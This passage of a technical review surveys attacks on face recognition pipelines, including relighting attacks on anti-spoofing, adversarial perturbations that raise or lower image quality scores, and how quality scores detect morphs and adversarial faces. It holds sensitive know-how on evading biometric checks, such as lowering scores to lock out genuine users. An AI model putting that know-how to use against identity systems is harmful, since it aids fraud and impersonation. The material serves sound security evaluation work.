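A lack of tuning, rather than the capture rules, could account for most of the low success rates on the commercial systems. Cao and colleagues also tested a different laboratory model on CelebA-Spoof, a collection of 625,537 images of 10,177 people. When they tuned the lighting to this model, the attack succeeded on 98.14% of 10,000 prints and screen pictures. When they reused two kinds of lighting that they had found with the first model, the rates fell to 31.6% and 10.5%, even though the test involved no capture rules.

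For the commercial test, Cao and colleagues report no results for the same prints under ordinary lighting, so we don't know whether the altered lighting helped. They describe the 500 photographs as "valid" without saying whether they excluded pictures that the systems had refused. If they did, the capture rules stopped additional attempts that the percentages don't include. The test covered only anti-spoofing, with no figures for quality scores or matching.

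An attacker may also get several tries. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) reports tests of the face-based age checks that adult websites use in Europe. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it worked within three attempts, since these systems sometimes reject an input for temporary reasons. Showing the camera a fake was the least effective method they tried, but it still worked in 5 of 10 cases. These systems estimate age and don't match identities, so the result isn't directly comparable. The counting rule does matter for a gate whose response to a bad picture is to ask for another. If each attempt at Company A's system had an independent 10.6% chance of success, three attempts would give

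$$1 - (1 - 0.106)^3 \approx 29\%.$$

For Company B, the figure would be about 9%. These figures are rough because attempts with the same print are unlikely to be independent, but a success rate per photograph can understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

### What later studies test instead

Later work has made other parts of the test more realistic by using a commercial service, Face++. *Adv-TGD* (2026) tests an impersonation attack on it with 100 pairs of faces from each of two collections, and *DiffAttack* (2026) also includes tests on it. Both papers measure quality by how natural the altered picture looks or how closely it resembles real photographs. Neither appears to report how many images would pass a quality check.

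The closest later study is by Parlayıcı and colleagues, who ran altered photographs through realistic face detection, alignment and cropping. They did not include a quality gate, but they found a problem that affects any pipeline test. Many papers on hiding faces from recognition reuse the same four matcher thresholds, which date back to at least 2021 and are supposed to make each matcher accept a stranger in 1% of comparisons. When a matcher receives whole photographs, as it does in several of these papers, it accepts strangers in 2.3% to 5.4% of comparisons at those thresholds. Correcting the thresholds more than halved two published success rates for impersonation.

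Cao and colleagues don't report a false match rate for their matcher, and a lenient matcher makes impersonation look easier regardless of the gate. This omission matters less for AdvColor than for most impersonation attacks, because the picture shows the right person, but it is another reason not to assume the 94% applies to a different system.

### Attackers who know about the defence

In the tuning test, AdvColor's overall success rate was 29% when the attack didn't take quality into account and 94% when it did. If Cao and colleagues had published only the 29% result, readers might have concluded that the later stages of the pipeline stop most attacks. Researchers have repeatedly made this mistake with other defences.

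*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. Under this definition, running existing attacks against a new quality gate doesn't count as an adaptive attack, because none of them were built with the gate in mind.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) cite earlier work by Carlini and Wagner to report that almost no defences were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017. By 2020, nearly all new defences were. The team then picked thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences and got around every one. Accuracy fell substantially below what the original papers had claimed, and for most of the defences it fell to that of a model with no defence.

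In many of the original papers, researchers reused an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one, so the test could still be weak. Tramèr and colleagues found no single method that worked against all thirteen defences, and they argue that each one needs its own attack. They also argue that nobody can know the value of the ideas behind the defences without a strong test, though they don't claim those ideas are worthless. Testing a quality gate as a defence therefore requires attacks designed to get past it.

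The defences in that study protected image classifiers, but Cao and colleagues provide an example from face recognition. They retrained the anti-spoofing model on pictures with altered lighting. The retrained model misclassified 19% of relit pictures, compared with 40% to 58% for eight existing defences. They then ran AdvColor again, against the retrained model. It fooled the model on 85% of pictures and had an overall success rate of 77%. Before retraining, those figures were 100% and 94%, so the retraining helped, but much less than one would expect from the 19% figure. The retraining also made the model worse on unaltered pictures, with an AUC of 0.86.

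Similar evidence exists for a pipeline with two checks. In *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested a matcher and an anti-spoofing model together, without a quality gate. They used 1,000 pairs of images from OULU-NPU, a collection of presentation attacks recorded on phones. Eight existing attacks that targeted only the matcher fooled both models in 0.6% to 3.6% of cases, while an attack that targeted both models succeeded in 14.7% to 56.5%. A second check can therefore appear to stop almost every attack if it is tested only against attacks that don't target it.

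Zhou and colleagues also show that targeting the anti-spoofing model as well as the matcher barely reduced the attack's success against the matcher. In one comparison, they added the anti-spoofing model as a second target to a basic attack on the matcher. Success against three matchers changed by no more than 0.3 percentage points, while joint success against the matcher and the anti-spoofing model rose from 2.2% to 40.9%.

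That 40.9% is for an anti-spoofing model that the attacker had a copy of. Against a different model, which the attacker had no copy of, the same change raised joint success only from 1.4% to 9.2%. The full version of the attack, which Zhou and colleagues designed to work better on unfamiliar models, reached 56.2% on the first model and 37.2% on the second. Keeping a model secret therefore lowered the attack's success rate, but the full version made up most of the difference.

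Secrecy could matter for quality gates too. Cao and colleagues describe their AdvColor attack as black-box because it receives only a yes or no from the anti-spoofing model, but it also uses each image's exact score from LightQNet, the same quality model the gate uses. An attacker facing a real system might not know which quality model it runs and might see only a request to try again. Success could then be well below 94%, or it could stay high if different quality models give high scores to the same images. Nobody seems to have repeated the test using different quality models for the gate and the attack.

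## Can the quality model itself be fooled?

Keeping a gate's quality model secret is useful only if an attacker could exploit the model. Most modern quality scores come from neural networks, so an attacker could target the score itself. Nearly all the evidence on such attacks concerns general image quality models, which predict how good a picture looks to people rather than how well a face will match.

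### How a small change moves a score

A quality model learns to give high scores to images with cues such as fine detail. Its training data cover only some of the possible pixel patterns, so adding a faint pattern to an image may raise its score without making it any sharper.

Many tiny effects can also add up in a quality model, just as they can in a matcher. For an alteration that changes pixel $i$ by a small amount $\delta_i$,

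$$Q(x+\delta) \approx Q(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the score's sensitivity to that pixel. If no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the largest possible rise is $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. Suppose a face image has 12,544 pixels, and changing any one of them by a single brightness level moves the score by 0.00002. Changing every pixel by two levels in the helpful direction raises the score by 0.50, enough to take a picture from 0.3 to 0.8. Real models are less regular, so the formula is only a guide to very small changes.

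*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No Reference Image Quality Models* (2024) illustrates with one picture how far an attack can move a quality score. People rated the picture 30.9 on average, and the attack raised the prediction of a model called DBCNN from 37.3 to 98.6. The proposed defence trains the model to keep the sum of sensitivities small, and the retrained model's prediction stayed at about 33.

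Reversing the sign of every change lowers the quality score instead of raising it. A dirty lens also lowers the score, but an adversarial change could do so while the photograph still looks fine. An attacker who could alter other people's photographs could then lock out a genuine user, and neither the user nor the staff would see why the photographs kept being rejected. The same method could keep a photograph out of a watchlist search.

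*Black-box Adversarial Attacks Against Image Quality Assessment Models* (2024) describes an attack that pushes quality scores up or down without access to the model's internals. On a standard collection of rated pictures, the rank correlation for the UNIQUE model fell from 0.97 to 0.01. The attack severely disrupts the ranking of the pictures, but the correlation doesn't show how many would cross a gate's threshold.

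### One pattern for many pictures

The first universal perturbations for raising quality scores date from 2022. A universal perturbation is a fixed pattern that works on many different pictures, so an attacker can compute it once and reuse it. Shumitskaya, Antsiferova and Vatolin (2022), in *Universal Perturbation Attack on Differentiable No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, computed one for each of seven no-reference models. On 200 new photographs, the pattern for a model called PaQ-2-PiQ raised scores on average 70% as much as alterations calculated separately for each picture. They suggest that such a model may have a general direction in which scores go up, whatever the picture shows.

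Shumitskaya and colleagues added the patterns to 20 videos and compared the rise in each model's score with the loss in PSNR. On their stability scale, a negative value means that the pattern raises the score even though it damages the picture. Four models were clearly vulnerable, with values from −3.8 to −5.3, and one, SPAQ, was clearly stable at 2.6. They also count KonCept512 (−0.3) and Nima (−0.1) as stable, although both are slightly below zero. MDTVSFA, which agreed best with human ratings, was among the four vulnerable models, so accuracy on ordinary pictures did not predict resistance to the patterns.

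The stronger patterns were easy to see, but a version concentrated in high-contrast areas was almost invisible and could still raise PaQ-2-PiQ's score. The follow-up, *Fast Adversarial CNN-based Perturbation Attack on No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (2023), uses a network to produce the alteration and reports better results than with the fixed pattern.

### Fifteen models and nine attacks

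In a much larger comparison, *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues, 2023) tested 15 quality models against nine attacks designed to raise the score. Three attacks used fixed patterns, and six computed a new alteration for each picture.

They rescaled each model's scores so that those before the attack lay between 0 and 1, then measured robustness in several ways. The simplest measure is the mean rise in score. Another compares the actual change with the largest possible change, on a logarithmic scale where 1 means the change was about a tenth of the maximum. They also measured how far the whole set of scores shifted, with negative values when scores fell. The table shows the mean rise for six models, and the shift under one attack of each type.

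| Model | Mean rise, all attacks | Shift, fixed pattern | Shift, separate alteration for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 0.104 | −0.390 | 1.403 |
| NIMA | 0.170 | −0.024 | 1.203 |
| RANK-IQA | 0.184 | 0.295 | 1.063 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.256 | 0.632 | 0.836 |
| SPAQ | 0.671 | 0.605 | 1.514 |
| FPR | 2.591 | 1.705 | 3.344 |

Antsiferova and colleagues conclude that all 15 models are susceptible, but that MANIQA, META-IQA, NIMA, RANK-IQA and MDTVSFA are highly resistant. For a security check, I'd put less weight on the averages, because an attacker would choose an attack that works. MANIQA has the smallest mean rise partly because some attacks lowered its scores, which offsets the attacks that raised them. Against the attack in the last column, MANIQA came twelfth out of 15 and CLIP-IQA came first. SPAQ, the most stable model in the 2022 study, had the fourth-largest mean rise.

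The more robust models tended to crop or resize their input. Face systems also do this when they align the face. But as Parlayıcı and colleagues found for attacks on the matcher, an attacker who accounts for alignment can recover much of the effectiveness the attack would otherwise lose.

### Defences, with and without the attacker's knowledge

In *Guardians of Image Quality*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2024) tested 25 defences against 14 attacks on seven quality models. Some defences clean the picture before scoring it, and some retrain the model on attacked pictures. Others, called certified defences, score many noisy copies of the picture and calculate a limit on how far a small alteration can change the score.

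The table covers some of the cleaning methods. The gap is the average difference between scores before and after an attack, as a percentage of the model's score range. The last column is the rank correlation with human ratings on unattacked images.

| Cleaning method | Gap, attacker unaware of it | Gap, adaptive attack | Correlation without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | – | 0.75 |
| Mirror the picture | 10% | 88% | 0.77 |
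| DISCO (a neural filter) | 9% | 55% | 0.69 |
| JPEG-style compression | 12% | 32% | 0.73 |
| DiffPure (a diffusion model) | 17% | 28% | 0.57 |
| Rotate the picture | 11% | 19% | 0.67 |

Mirroring is an excellent defence only when the attacker doesn't know about it. Methods with some randomness, such as rotation, worked better against informed attackers because an attack can't adapt to them as precisely. These results are averages with a very wide spread, and Gushchin and colleagues conclude that no defence works in every situation. Randomness would also have a drawback at a gate, since a genuine user whose photograph scores near the threshold might pass on one attempt and fail on the next with the same picture.

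The certified defences generally kept scores closer to their original values. One guaranteed that a small enough alteration could move the score by at most about 1.3% of its range, on average. In principle, a gate could raise its threshold by the guaranteed amount to compensate. But the guarantee covers only small alterations, each picture needs many passes through the model, and the team tested these defences on just ten images per attack.

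### Why a score is harder to defend than a label

An attack on a quality model can change the right answer as well as the model's score, which makes the model's error hard to measure. Image classifiers don't have this problem, because an altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. Suppose people rate a photograph 60 out of 100, and an attacker adds faint grain that raises the model's score to 85. That score is too high, but the correct one may no longer be 60, because the grain has made the picture slightly worse. It could be 57 or 50, and nobody has asked people to rate the altered version.

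This causes trouble for adversarial training, which retrains a model on attacked examples with the correct answers attached. *Increasing the Robustness of Image Quality Assessment Models Through Adversarial Training* (2024) points out that even an attack that leaves the model's score unchanged probably changes the real quality. New human ratings for every attacked picture would cost far too much, so the method estimates them. One version multiplies the original rating $y$ by the similarity between the two pictures:

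$$y' = \text{SSIM}(x,\, x+\delta)\; y.$$

An SSIM of 0.95 lowers the label in the example from 60 to 57. This reduction is plausible for visible grain, but any weakness in SSIM as a measure of damage also affects the label.

A classifier can become more robust by ignoring small changes, but a quality model has to notice them. If it stops responding to faint noise, it may also miss the slight blur it is supposed to detect. Attackers, in turn, need to limit visible changes more tightly than they would against a classifier, according to *Exploring Vulnerabilities of No-Reference Image Quality Assessment Models* (2024). If an alteration visibly changes the picture's quality, a different score may be correct.

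### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent defences try to lose less accuracy on ordinary pictures. In *Robustness as Architecture*, Meleshin, Chistyakova and colleagues (2025) changed the network's design. An ordinary layer can magnify a small alteration to its input, so they added an approximately orthogonal layer, which roughly preserves the distances between inputs. They then removed some of the network's weights and briefly retrained it.

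The effect of the redesign depended on the model. For Linearity, it cut the rise in score under a simple attack by about a third (from 0.409 to 0.261 on the study's index), more than adversarial training or the penalty on sensitivities did. The correlation with human ratings barely fell, from 0.926 to 0.921. For KonCept under a stronger attack, the index was 1.190 for the original model, 0.534 after the redesign and only 0.078 after adversarial training, but adversarial training reduced the correlation much more than the redesign did. For TReS, which uses a transformer, the redesign left the index almost unchanged under the stronger attack and slightly increased it under the simple one. Meleshin and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the method for convolutional networks, so it is unlikely to transfer directly to a transformer such as ViT-FIQA.

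*BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, February 2026) presents a full-reference model trained on groups of pictures in which half were left unaltered as "anchors". If an attacked picture's original rating lies between those of two anchors, its predicted score should too, and training penalises the model when it doesn't. This avoids assigning a new label to each attacked picture, and assumes only that the attack hasn't changed the picture's quality enough to disturb the order.

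They also prove a limit on the error. Suppose the model scores each anchor to within $a$ of its rating, each attacked picture has anchors within $b$ of its own rating on either side, and no prediction breaks the order by more than a fraction $v$ of the group's range $R$. Then the largest error $E$ satisfies

$$E \leq a + b + Rv.$$

In their example on a ten-point scale, the limit is $0.1 + 0.25 + 10 \times 0.01 = 0.45$. It applies to groups of pictures that meet these conditions, so it gives no guarantee for a new picture under a new attack.

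The table shows the rank correlation with human ratings on the KADID-10k collection. All four attacks differ from the one used in training. FACPA is the 2023 follow-up to the universal perturbations.

| BiRQA version | No attack | FGSM | C&W | AutoAttack | FACPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.954 | 0.568 | 0.295 | 0.350 | 0.503 |
| Adversarial training, original labels | 0.902 | 0.571 | 0.291 | 0.357 | 0.502 |
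| Adversarial training, adjusted labels | 0.907 | 0.801 | 0.573 | 0.560 | 0.788 |
| Adversarial training with anchors | 0.941 | 0.832 | 0.610 | 0.597 | 0.813 |

Adversarial training with the original labels achieved almost nothing, which is good evidence that the uncertain label is a practical problem. Adjusting the labels brought most of the improvement under attack. The anchors added a little more and recovered most of the accuracy lost on unattacked pictures. Even so, the correlation was about 0.6 under the two strongest attacks, which means many pictures were still ranked in the wrong order. A gate couldn't use BiRQA itself because BiRQA needs the original picture, but the same training might work for a no-reference model.

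### How far does this apply to face quality models?

Three searches found no published attack aimed at the scores of SER-FIQ, MagFace or CR-FIQA. The searches didn't include OFIQ by name, so they are weaker evidence about that software.

It is reasonably well established that small, deliberate alterations can move a face embedding, which is the basis of Babnik and colleagues' FaceQAN method, and that an attack can take a face quality score into account, as Cao and colleagues did with LightQNet in their pipeline test. However, a higher LightQNet score in that test doesn't prove that the model made a mistake, because better lighting can improve a photograph's actual quality.

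The rest of this section is inference. MagFace and CR-FIQA compute their scores with neural networks, so an attacker with a copy of the network could work out how each pixel affects the score. I expect this makes them vulnerable, but nobody has published how large those effects are. SER-FIQ's random dropout might offer some protection, as randomness did in the 2024 benchmark of defences, but combining 100 passes averages out much of that randomness. Aligned faces look far more alike than everyday photographs do, so a fixed pattern might work on a larger share of them.

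Face quality gives a defender one advantage, because a researcher can estimate the correct score after an attack without human ratings. The score is meant to reflect how useful an image is for matching, so the researcher can compare the altered picture with other photographs of the same person. The estimate would still depend on the matcher, because an alteration that ruins a match in one recognition model may have little effect in another.

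### When the score and the matcher share a network

Some systems could use one network for both jobs, as MagFace allows. A single alteration then affects the match and the quality score together.

Reading the quality score from the recognition network's embedding could help an attacker, because a copy of that one network shows how an alteration affects both the score and the match. If the networks are separate, the attacker needs copies of both, or an alteration made for one that also works on the other. A score read from the embedding may also become acceptable without extra work once the altered face is close enough to the target.

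Raising the match score could also conflict with raising the quality score. Suppose an attacker could raise either score by 0.40 with an alteration of a given size by targeting that score alone. If the same changes are best for both scores, both rise by 0.40. If the best changes for one score have no effect on the other (their directions are at right angles), an even compromise of the same size raises each by about 0.28. If the directions are 120 degrees apart, so that the best changes for one score partly lower the other, each rises by only 0.20.

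But an attacker whose picture already passes the gate only has to keep its quality score from falling. At right angles this costs nothing, and the match score still rises by the full 0.40. At 120 degrees it rises by about 0.35. A conflict would therefore have to be strong to protect a system whose gate has a lenient threshold. (The example treats both scores as straight-line functions of the alteration, which is only roughly true for small changes.)

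With MagFace, the angle probably changes during an attack. MagFace is trained to give longer embeddings, and so higher quality scores, to faces close to one person's class centre. An impersonation image moving away from its own subject may pass through a region where embeddings are short and scores are low. Closer to the target, further movement could improve both the match and the score. A dodging image that moves away from its subject without approaching anybody else might stay in the low-scoring region, so I expect dodging to conflict with the quality score more than impersonation does.

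No experiment seems to have tested this on a shared network. The nearest evidence comes from attacks with two aims on separate models, which suggests that an attack can pursue both aims with little loss to either. In Cao and colleagues' test, taking quality into account made the attack only slightly less effective against the anti-spoofing model. Zhou and colleagues found that their attack on both a matcher and an anti-spoofing model produced better visual quality than earlier attacks. They explain that anti-spoofing models detect artefacts, so an alteration that has to fool one ends up with fewer of them. However, they did not measure face quality scores.

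*Improving Visual Quality and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2023) reports altered faces with better visual quality than the attacker's unaltered pictures. The method combines the attack with image restoration, which may account for much of the gain. Even so, the result shows that an attack can fool a matcher without making the picture worse.

Using separate networks for quality assessment and recognition would at least force an attacker to fool two models, but it may make the quality check less accurate on ordinary photographs, as happened with SER-FIQ.

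## Can quality scores pick out attack images?

Quality scores might help against attacks even when most attack images pass the gate. A gate rejects only low scores, whereas a detector can flag any score typical of attacks, high or low. Suppose genuine photographs score between 0.5 and 0.8 and attack images all score about 0.9. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 would accept every attack image, but a detector that rejected everything above 0.85 would reject all of them and no genuine photographs.

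Most of the evidence on face quality scores as detectors comes from morphs, the blended faces that can match two people.

### Ten quality measures and fifteen sets of morphs

The largest test seems to be *Face Morphing Attacks and Face Image Quality* (2022), in which Fu and Damer applied ten no-reference measures to five collections of genuine photographs and morphs. Five of the measures assess how suitable a face image is for recognition, and five assess general image quality. Four of the six morphing techniques (OpenCV, FaceMorpher, WebMorph and AMSL) line up the landmarks of two faces and blend the pixels, which can leave ghostly traces around the hair. The other two, StyleGAN 2 and MorGAN, generate a new face with a neural network. One collection exists both as digital files and as scanned prints, which brings the total to 15 sets of morphs.

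APCER is the share of attack images that a detector accepts as genuine, and BPCER is the share of genuine images that it rejects as attacks. Moving the detector's threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. The equal error rate is the value of both at the threshold where they are equal. At an equal error rate of 0.258, for example, a detector accepts 25.8% of morphs and rejects 25.8% of genuine photographs. Random guessing gives an equal error rate of 0.5.

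The table shows the average over the 15 sets. The last column gives the rule that worked better on average for each measure.

| Measure | Designed for | Mean equal error rate | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | Faces | 0.258 | Reject low quality |
| CNNIQA | Any picture | 0.278 | Reject high quality |
| dipIQ | Any picture | 0.320 | Reject high quality |
| rankIQ | Faces | 0.385 | Reject high quality |
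| BRISQUE | Any picture | 0.425 | Reject low quality |
| SER-FIQ | Faces | 0.429 | Reject low quality |
| SDD-FIQA | Faces | 0.434 | Reject low quality |
| DBCNN | Any picture | 0.486 | Reject high quality |
| UNIQUE | Any picture | 0.494 | Reject low quality |
| FaceQnet | Faces | 0.496 | Reject low quality |

MagFace did best and was better than chance on all 15 sets. Its equal error rate was as low as 0.07 for StyleGAN 2 morphs in one collection, but between 0.24 and 0.31 for most of the blended morphs. Fu and Damer suggest that a morph has to stay fairly close to two people's class centres, so it can't get close enough to either for a high MagFace score. Printing and scanning hardly changed the error rate (0.243 for the digital files and 0.251 for the scans), which matters because many people apply for passports with printed photographs.

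SER-FIQ, which gives higher scores to images with stable embeddings, was close to chance at picking out most of the blended morphs. The embedding of a blend of two faces can apparently be as stable as that of a photograph of one face.

### When morphs score higher than genuine photographs

For four of the ten measures, rejecting high-quality images worked better than rejecting low-quality ones, because genuine photographs tended to get worse ratings. On CNNIQA and BRISQUE, a lower score means a better picture. Two FaceMorpher morphs scored 19.4 and 18.2 on CNNIQA, better than the 39.5 and 34.1 for two sample photographs of real people from the FERET collection.

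If a measure scores morphs higher than genuine photographs, a minimum-quality rule based on it would reject genuine photographs first. CNNIQA's best result was an equal error rate of 0.036, for FaceMorpher morphs in FRLL, a collection of studio portraits. A detector that flagged high scores as morphs would therefore be right about 96% of the time. A quality check that rejected low scores at the same threshold would accept 96% of the morphs and reject 96% of the genuine photographs.

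Fu and Damer attribute CNNIQA's success to the way it rates a picture in small patches, which makes it sensitive to local damage. That doesn't explain why it rated the morphs as better. Averaging two photographs may smooth away grain and skin texture, which some measures could treat as an improvement, but they didn't test this.

The direction can also change from one collection to another. Rejecting images with high DBCNN quality scores gave an equal error rate of 0.088 for AMSL morphs in FRLL, but 0.945 for OpenCV morphs in FERET. The FERET result is far worse than guessing because the genuine photographs there scored higher than the morphs. BRISQUE also changed direction between these two collections, but the opposite way. FERET dates from the early 1990s, and Fu and Damer suggest that its outdated cameras explain why its genuine photographs get unusual scores. A general quality measure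 may therefore reflect the camera as much as the morphing.

Some statistics hide this problem. To show how far apart the scores of morphs and genuine photographs are, the study uses the Fisher discriminant ratio,

$$\text{FDR} = \frac{(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2},$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the mean scores of the two groups and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ their standard deviations. Squaring the difference removes its sign. DBCNN's ratio for the OpenCV morphs in FERET was 5.23, the second highest in the whole study, yet this is the case with the equal error rate of 0.945. The scores separate the two groups very well, but only for somebody who already knows which group scores higher.

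Fu and Damer describe the approach as unsupervised because it needs no training on morphs. But they chose whether to reject high or low scores on each measure by checking which gave the lower average error, which requires examples of morphs. An operator facing an unfamiliar kind of morph couldn't make that choice confidently. MagFace is the main exception, because rejecting low scores worked at least somewhat on every set.

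### Moving a threshold to other photographs

The equal error rate also depends on finding the right threshold for each set, but in practice an operator has to choose one threshold in advance. To test the effect, the study set a threshold on the genuine photographs of one collection and applied it to the others. The table shows the results for the MagFace threshold that rejects 20% of genuine photographs in FRLL.

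| Collection | Genuine photographs rejected | OpenCV morphs accepted | StyleGAN 2 morphs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRLL | 20% | 34% | 1% |
| FERET | 30% | 19% | 4% |
| FRGC | 31% | 32% | 4% |
| LMA-DRD, digital | 17% | 38% | – |
| LMA-DRD, printed and scanned | 20% | 31% | – |
| MorGAN | 100% | 0% | – |

On FRLL itself, the threshold stopped nearly all the StyleGAN 2 morphs but missed a third of the OpenCV morphs and 42% of the AMSL ones. It also worked reasonably well on FERET, FRGC and LMA-DRD, though on the first two it rejected genuine people about 1.5 times as often as on FRLL.

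MagFace rejected every genuine photograph in the MorGAN collection, where the images measure only 64 by 64 pixels and therefore all get low scores. The 0% in the third column comes from rejecting every image, not from perfect detection. When Fu and Damer instead set the threshold on MorGAN's genuine photographs, MagFace accepted every image in the other collections, including all the morphs.

CNNIQA's thresholds transferred less well between datasets. The threshold that rejected 20% of genuine photographs in FRLL rejected 62% of those in FRGC and 81% of the digital ones in LMA-DRD.

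Fu and Damer conclude that MagFace and CNNIQA can detect unfamiliar morphs with an accuracy of over 70%, which requires the average of APCER and BPCER to be below 0.30. MagFace met this standard with thresholds from five of the six sources (all except MorGAN), while CNNIQA met it with only two. The conclusion is reasonable for MagFace on photographs of decent resolution, but seems too strong for CNNIQA.

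### How many alarms would be false?

Accuracy of 70% or so would be of little use at a passport office, because very few applicants submit morphs. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 10 of them submit OpenCV morphs. The office uses the MagFace threshold from FRLL, and its photographs behave like those in that collection. The detector then flags

$$0.20 \times 9{,}990 \approx 2{,}000$$

genuine applicants, and catches

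$$0.66 \times 10 = 6.6$$

morphs. Staff would have to examine about 300 photographs for every morph among them, and they might not recognise it. Fu and Damer cite an experiment in which 56 people, some of them experienced, found it difficult to spot morphs when they saw one picture at a time.

Catching more morphs would barely help, because the detector flags too many genuine photographs. If all 10 morphs were StyleGAN 2 morphs, the detector would catch nearly all of them, but only one flagged photograph in 200 would be a morph. For half of the flagged photographs to be morphs in the OpenCV case, the detector would have to flag fewer than 0.07% of genuine photographs while still catching 6.6 of the 10 morphs. An operator could lower the threshold to flag fewer people, but then more morphs would pass.

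### Newer morphs score higher

The 2022 results cover older morphing techniques. *StableMorph* (Kabbani, Raja and colleagues, 2025) presents a technique based on a diffusion model, a type of image generator that turns random noise into a picture. It compares the resulting morphs with genuine photographs and morphs from five earlier methods. The table shows mean scores for some of these on FRLL. The OFIQ score is the overall quality score from the free reference software, which uses MagFace, and sharpness is one of OFIQ's separate checks. Higher is better in every column.

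| Images | OFIQ score | SDD-FIQA | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine photographs | 56.6 | 73.6 | 95.7 |
| MIPGAN-I (older neural network) | 43.6 | 74.7 | 58.4 |
| FaceMorpher (blended) | 61.0 | 76.8 | 19.7 |
| MorDIFF (diffusion) | 71.3 | 79.3 | 75.3 |
| StableMorph (diffusion) | 85.4 | 78.0 | 96.5 |

Both diffusion methods got higher OFIQ scores than the genuine photographs, and StableMorph's were much higher. The result was similar on FRGC, where genuine photographs averaged 61.9 and StableMorph averaged 85.4. Rejecting images with low MagFace scores, the most successful rule in 2022, would therefore reject genuine photographs before these morphs.

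The FaceMorpher row is puzzling because in 2022 MagFace gave FaceMorpher morphs from the same collection lower scores than genuine photographs. The choice of genuine photographs may explain the difference. Fu and Damer used 204 frontal ones, while Kabbani and colleagues list 1,020 images for FRLL, which includes a variety of poses. If the average Kabbani and colleagues report includes turned heads, it would understate how well an ordinary passport photograph scores, and the gap between genuine photographs and StableMorph may be smaller than it looks. This wouldn't affect the comparison among the morphs, where the diffusion methods clearly score higher than the older ones.

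Kabbani and colleagues point out that quality checks are becoming part of online applications for identity documents, so the system can reject a poor-quality morph without recognising it as a morph. The sharpness column supports this for FaceMorpher, whose morphs were much blurrier than the studio portraits, but not for StableMorph.

A detector could in principle treat very high scores as suspicious. But it would also need to catch the older morphs with low scores, and genuine photographs fall on both sides. The standard deviation of the OFIQ score on FRLL was 21.0 for genuine photographs, 12.2 for MIPGAN-I and 8.3 for StableMorph. Suppose the scores follow bell curves and the detector accepts only images between 50 and 75. It would catch about 90% of the StableMorph images and 70% of the MIPGAN-I ones, but it would reject about 57% of genuine photographs. (Kabbani and colleagues report how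 the scores are distributed and don't test a detector, so this is only a rough calculation.)

*MorDIFF* (2023), co-authored by Damer, cites the earlier study as evidence that quality measures can separate morphs from genuine photographs "to a small degree". *Rank-based No-reference Quality Assessment for Face Swapping* (2024) argues that face quality methods generalise less well to face swaps, which also change the apparent identity, because the methods are trained on real faces.

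Quality scores may be more useful as a supplement to a morph detector. *V-MAD* (2024) tests detectors that compare the document photograph with video frames of the traveller at an automatic gate. The comparison should be more reliable when the frame is clear, so the method gives more weight to frames with high quality scores. This somewhat reduced the errors of every detector tested and worked slightly better than using only the best frame. MagFace, SER-FIQ and CR-FIQA all helped by similar amounts. The scores are computed on the video frames, so they aren't evidence that the document photograph is a morph.

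### Quality features and adversarial images

Researchers have tried to detect adversarial images through image quality since at least 2017, when *Using image quality metrics to identify adversarial imagery for deep learning networks* investigated no-reference measures for this purpose. Akhtar, Monteiro and Falk took the same approach in *Adversarial Examples Detection Using No-Reference Image Quality Features* (2018). The approach makes sense because some of these measures, such as BRISQUE, check how far a picture departs from the usual statistics of natural photographs, which an adversarial pattern may disturb. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) also uses natural scene statistics.

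Unlike a quality gate, a detector of this type can combine several features and learn which patterns indicate an attack, so it can flag a picture that doesn't look bad. The closest equivalent for faces is Galbally and colleagues' work on self-referenced measures, which dealt with prints and screens.

Feng and Cai (2020), in *Towards Robust Classification with Image Quality Assessment*, report that their detector effectively identifies both poor-quality and adversarial images. They tested it with an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday objects. Catching both suits a system meant only to avoid wrong answers, but it is less suitable for security, because staff can't tell from an alarm whether the cause is an attacker or a dirty lens. The result also may not hold for faces, where a matcher compares embeddings instead of choosing a category.

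### The 2025 challenge on adversarial faces

The best recent evidence on detecting adversarial faces comes from a competition at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics, described in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025). The organisers gave teams clean and adversarial faces from CelebA and LFW to train on, with the adversarial ones produced by ten attack methods. For the private test, they made 44,000 dodging images and 220,000 impersonation images from good-quality photographs similar to those in visa applications. They used four attack methods, three of which the teams hadn't seen in training.

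The table shows the published results of the detection track. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Entry | Adversarial images accepted (APCER) | Clean images rejected (BPCER) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab-0 | 0.19% | 3.47% | 0.9995 |
| BioLab-1 | 0.16% | 16.98% | 0.9992 |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% | 0.9888 |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% | 0.9967 |
| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% | 0.4661 |

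BioLab-0 won, missing about one adversarial image in 500 and rejecting about one clean image in 29. SaeidUCC rejected no clean images, but only because it accepted every image, including the adversarial ones.

These error rates are far lower than those of quality scores on morphs, though the attacks differ and the comparison is loose. Neither of the two designs that Tremoço and colleagues describe uses quality scores. BioLab built a small neural network to find fine-grained traces of an attack. It learned to recognise each of the ten training attacks separately, then added up its scores for them. Team-Roma's network received each picture along with several processed copies, including compressed and greyscale ones. This has something in common with self-referenced quality measures, but the network learned which features to use through training.

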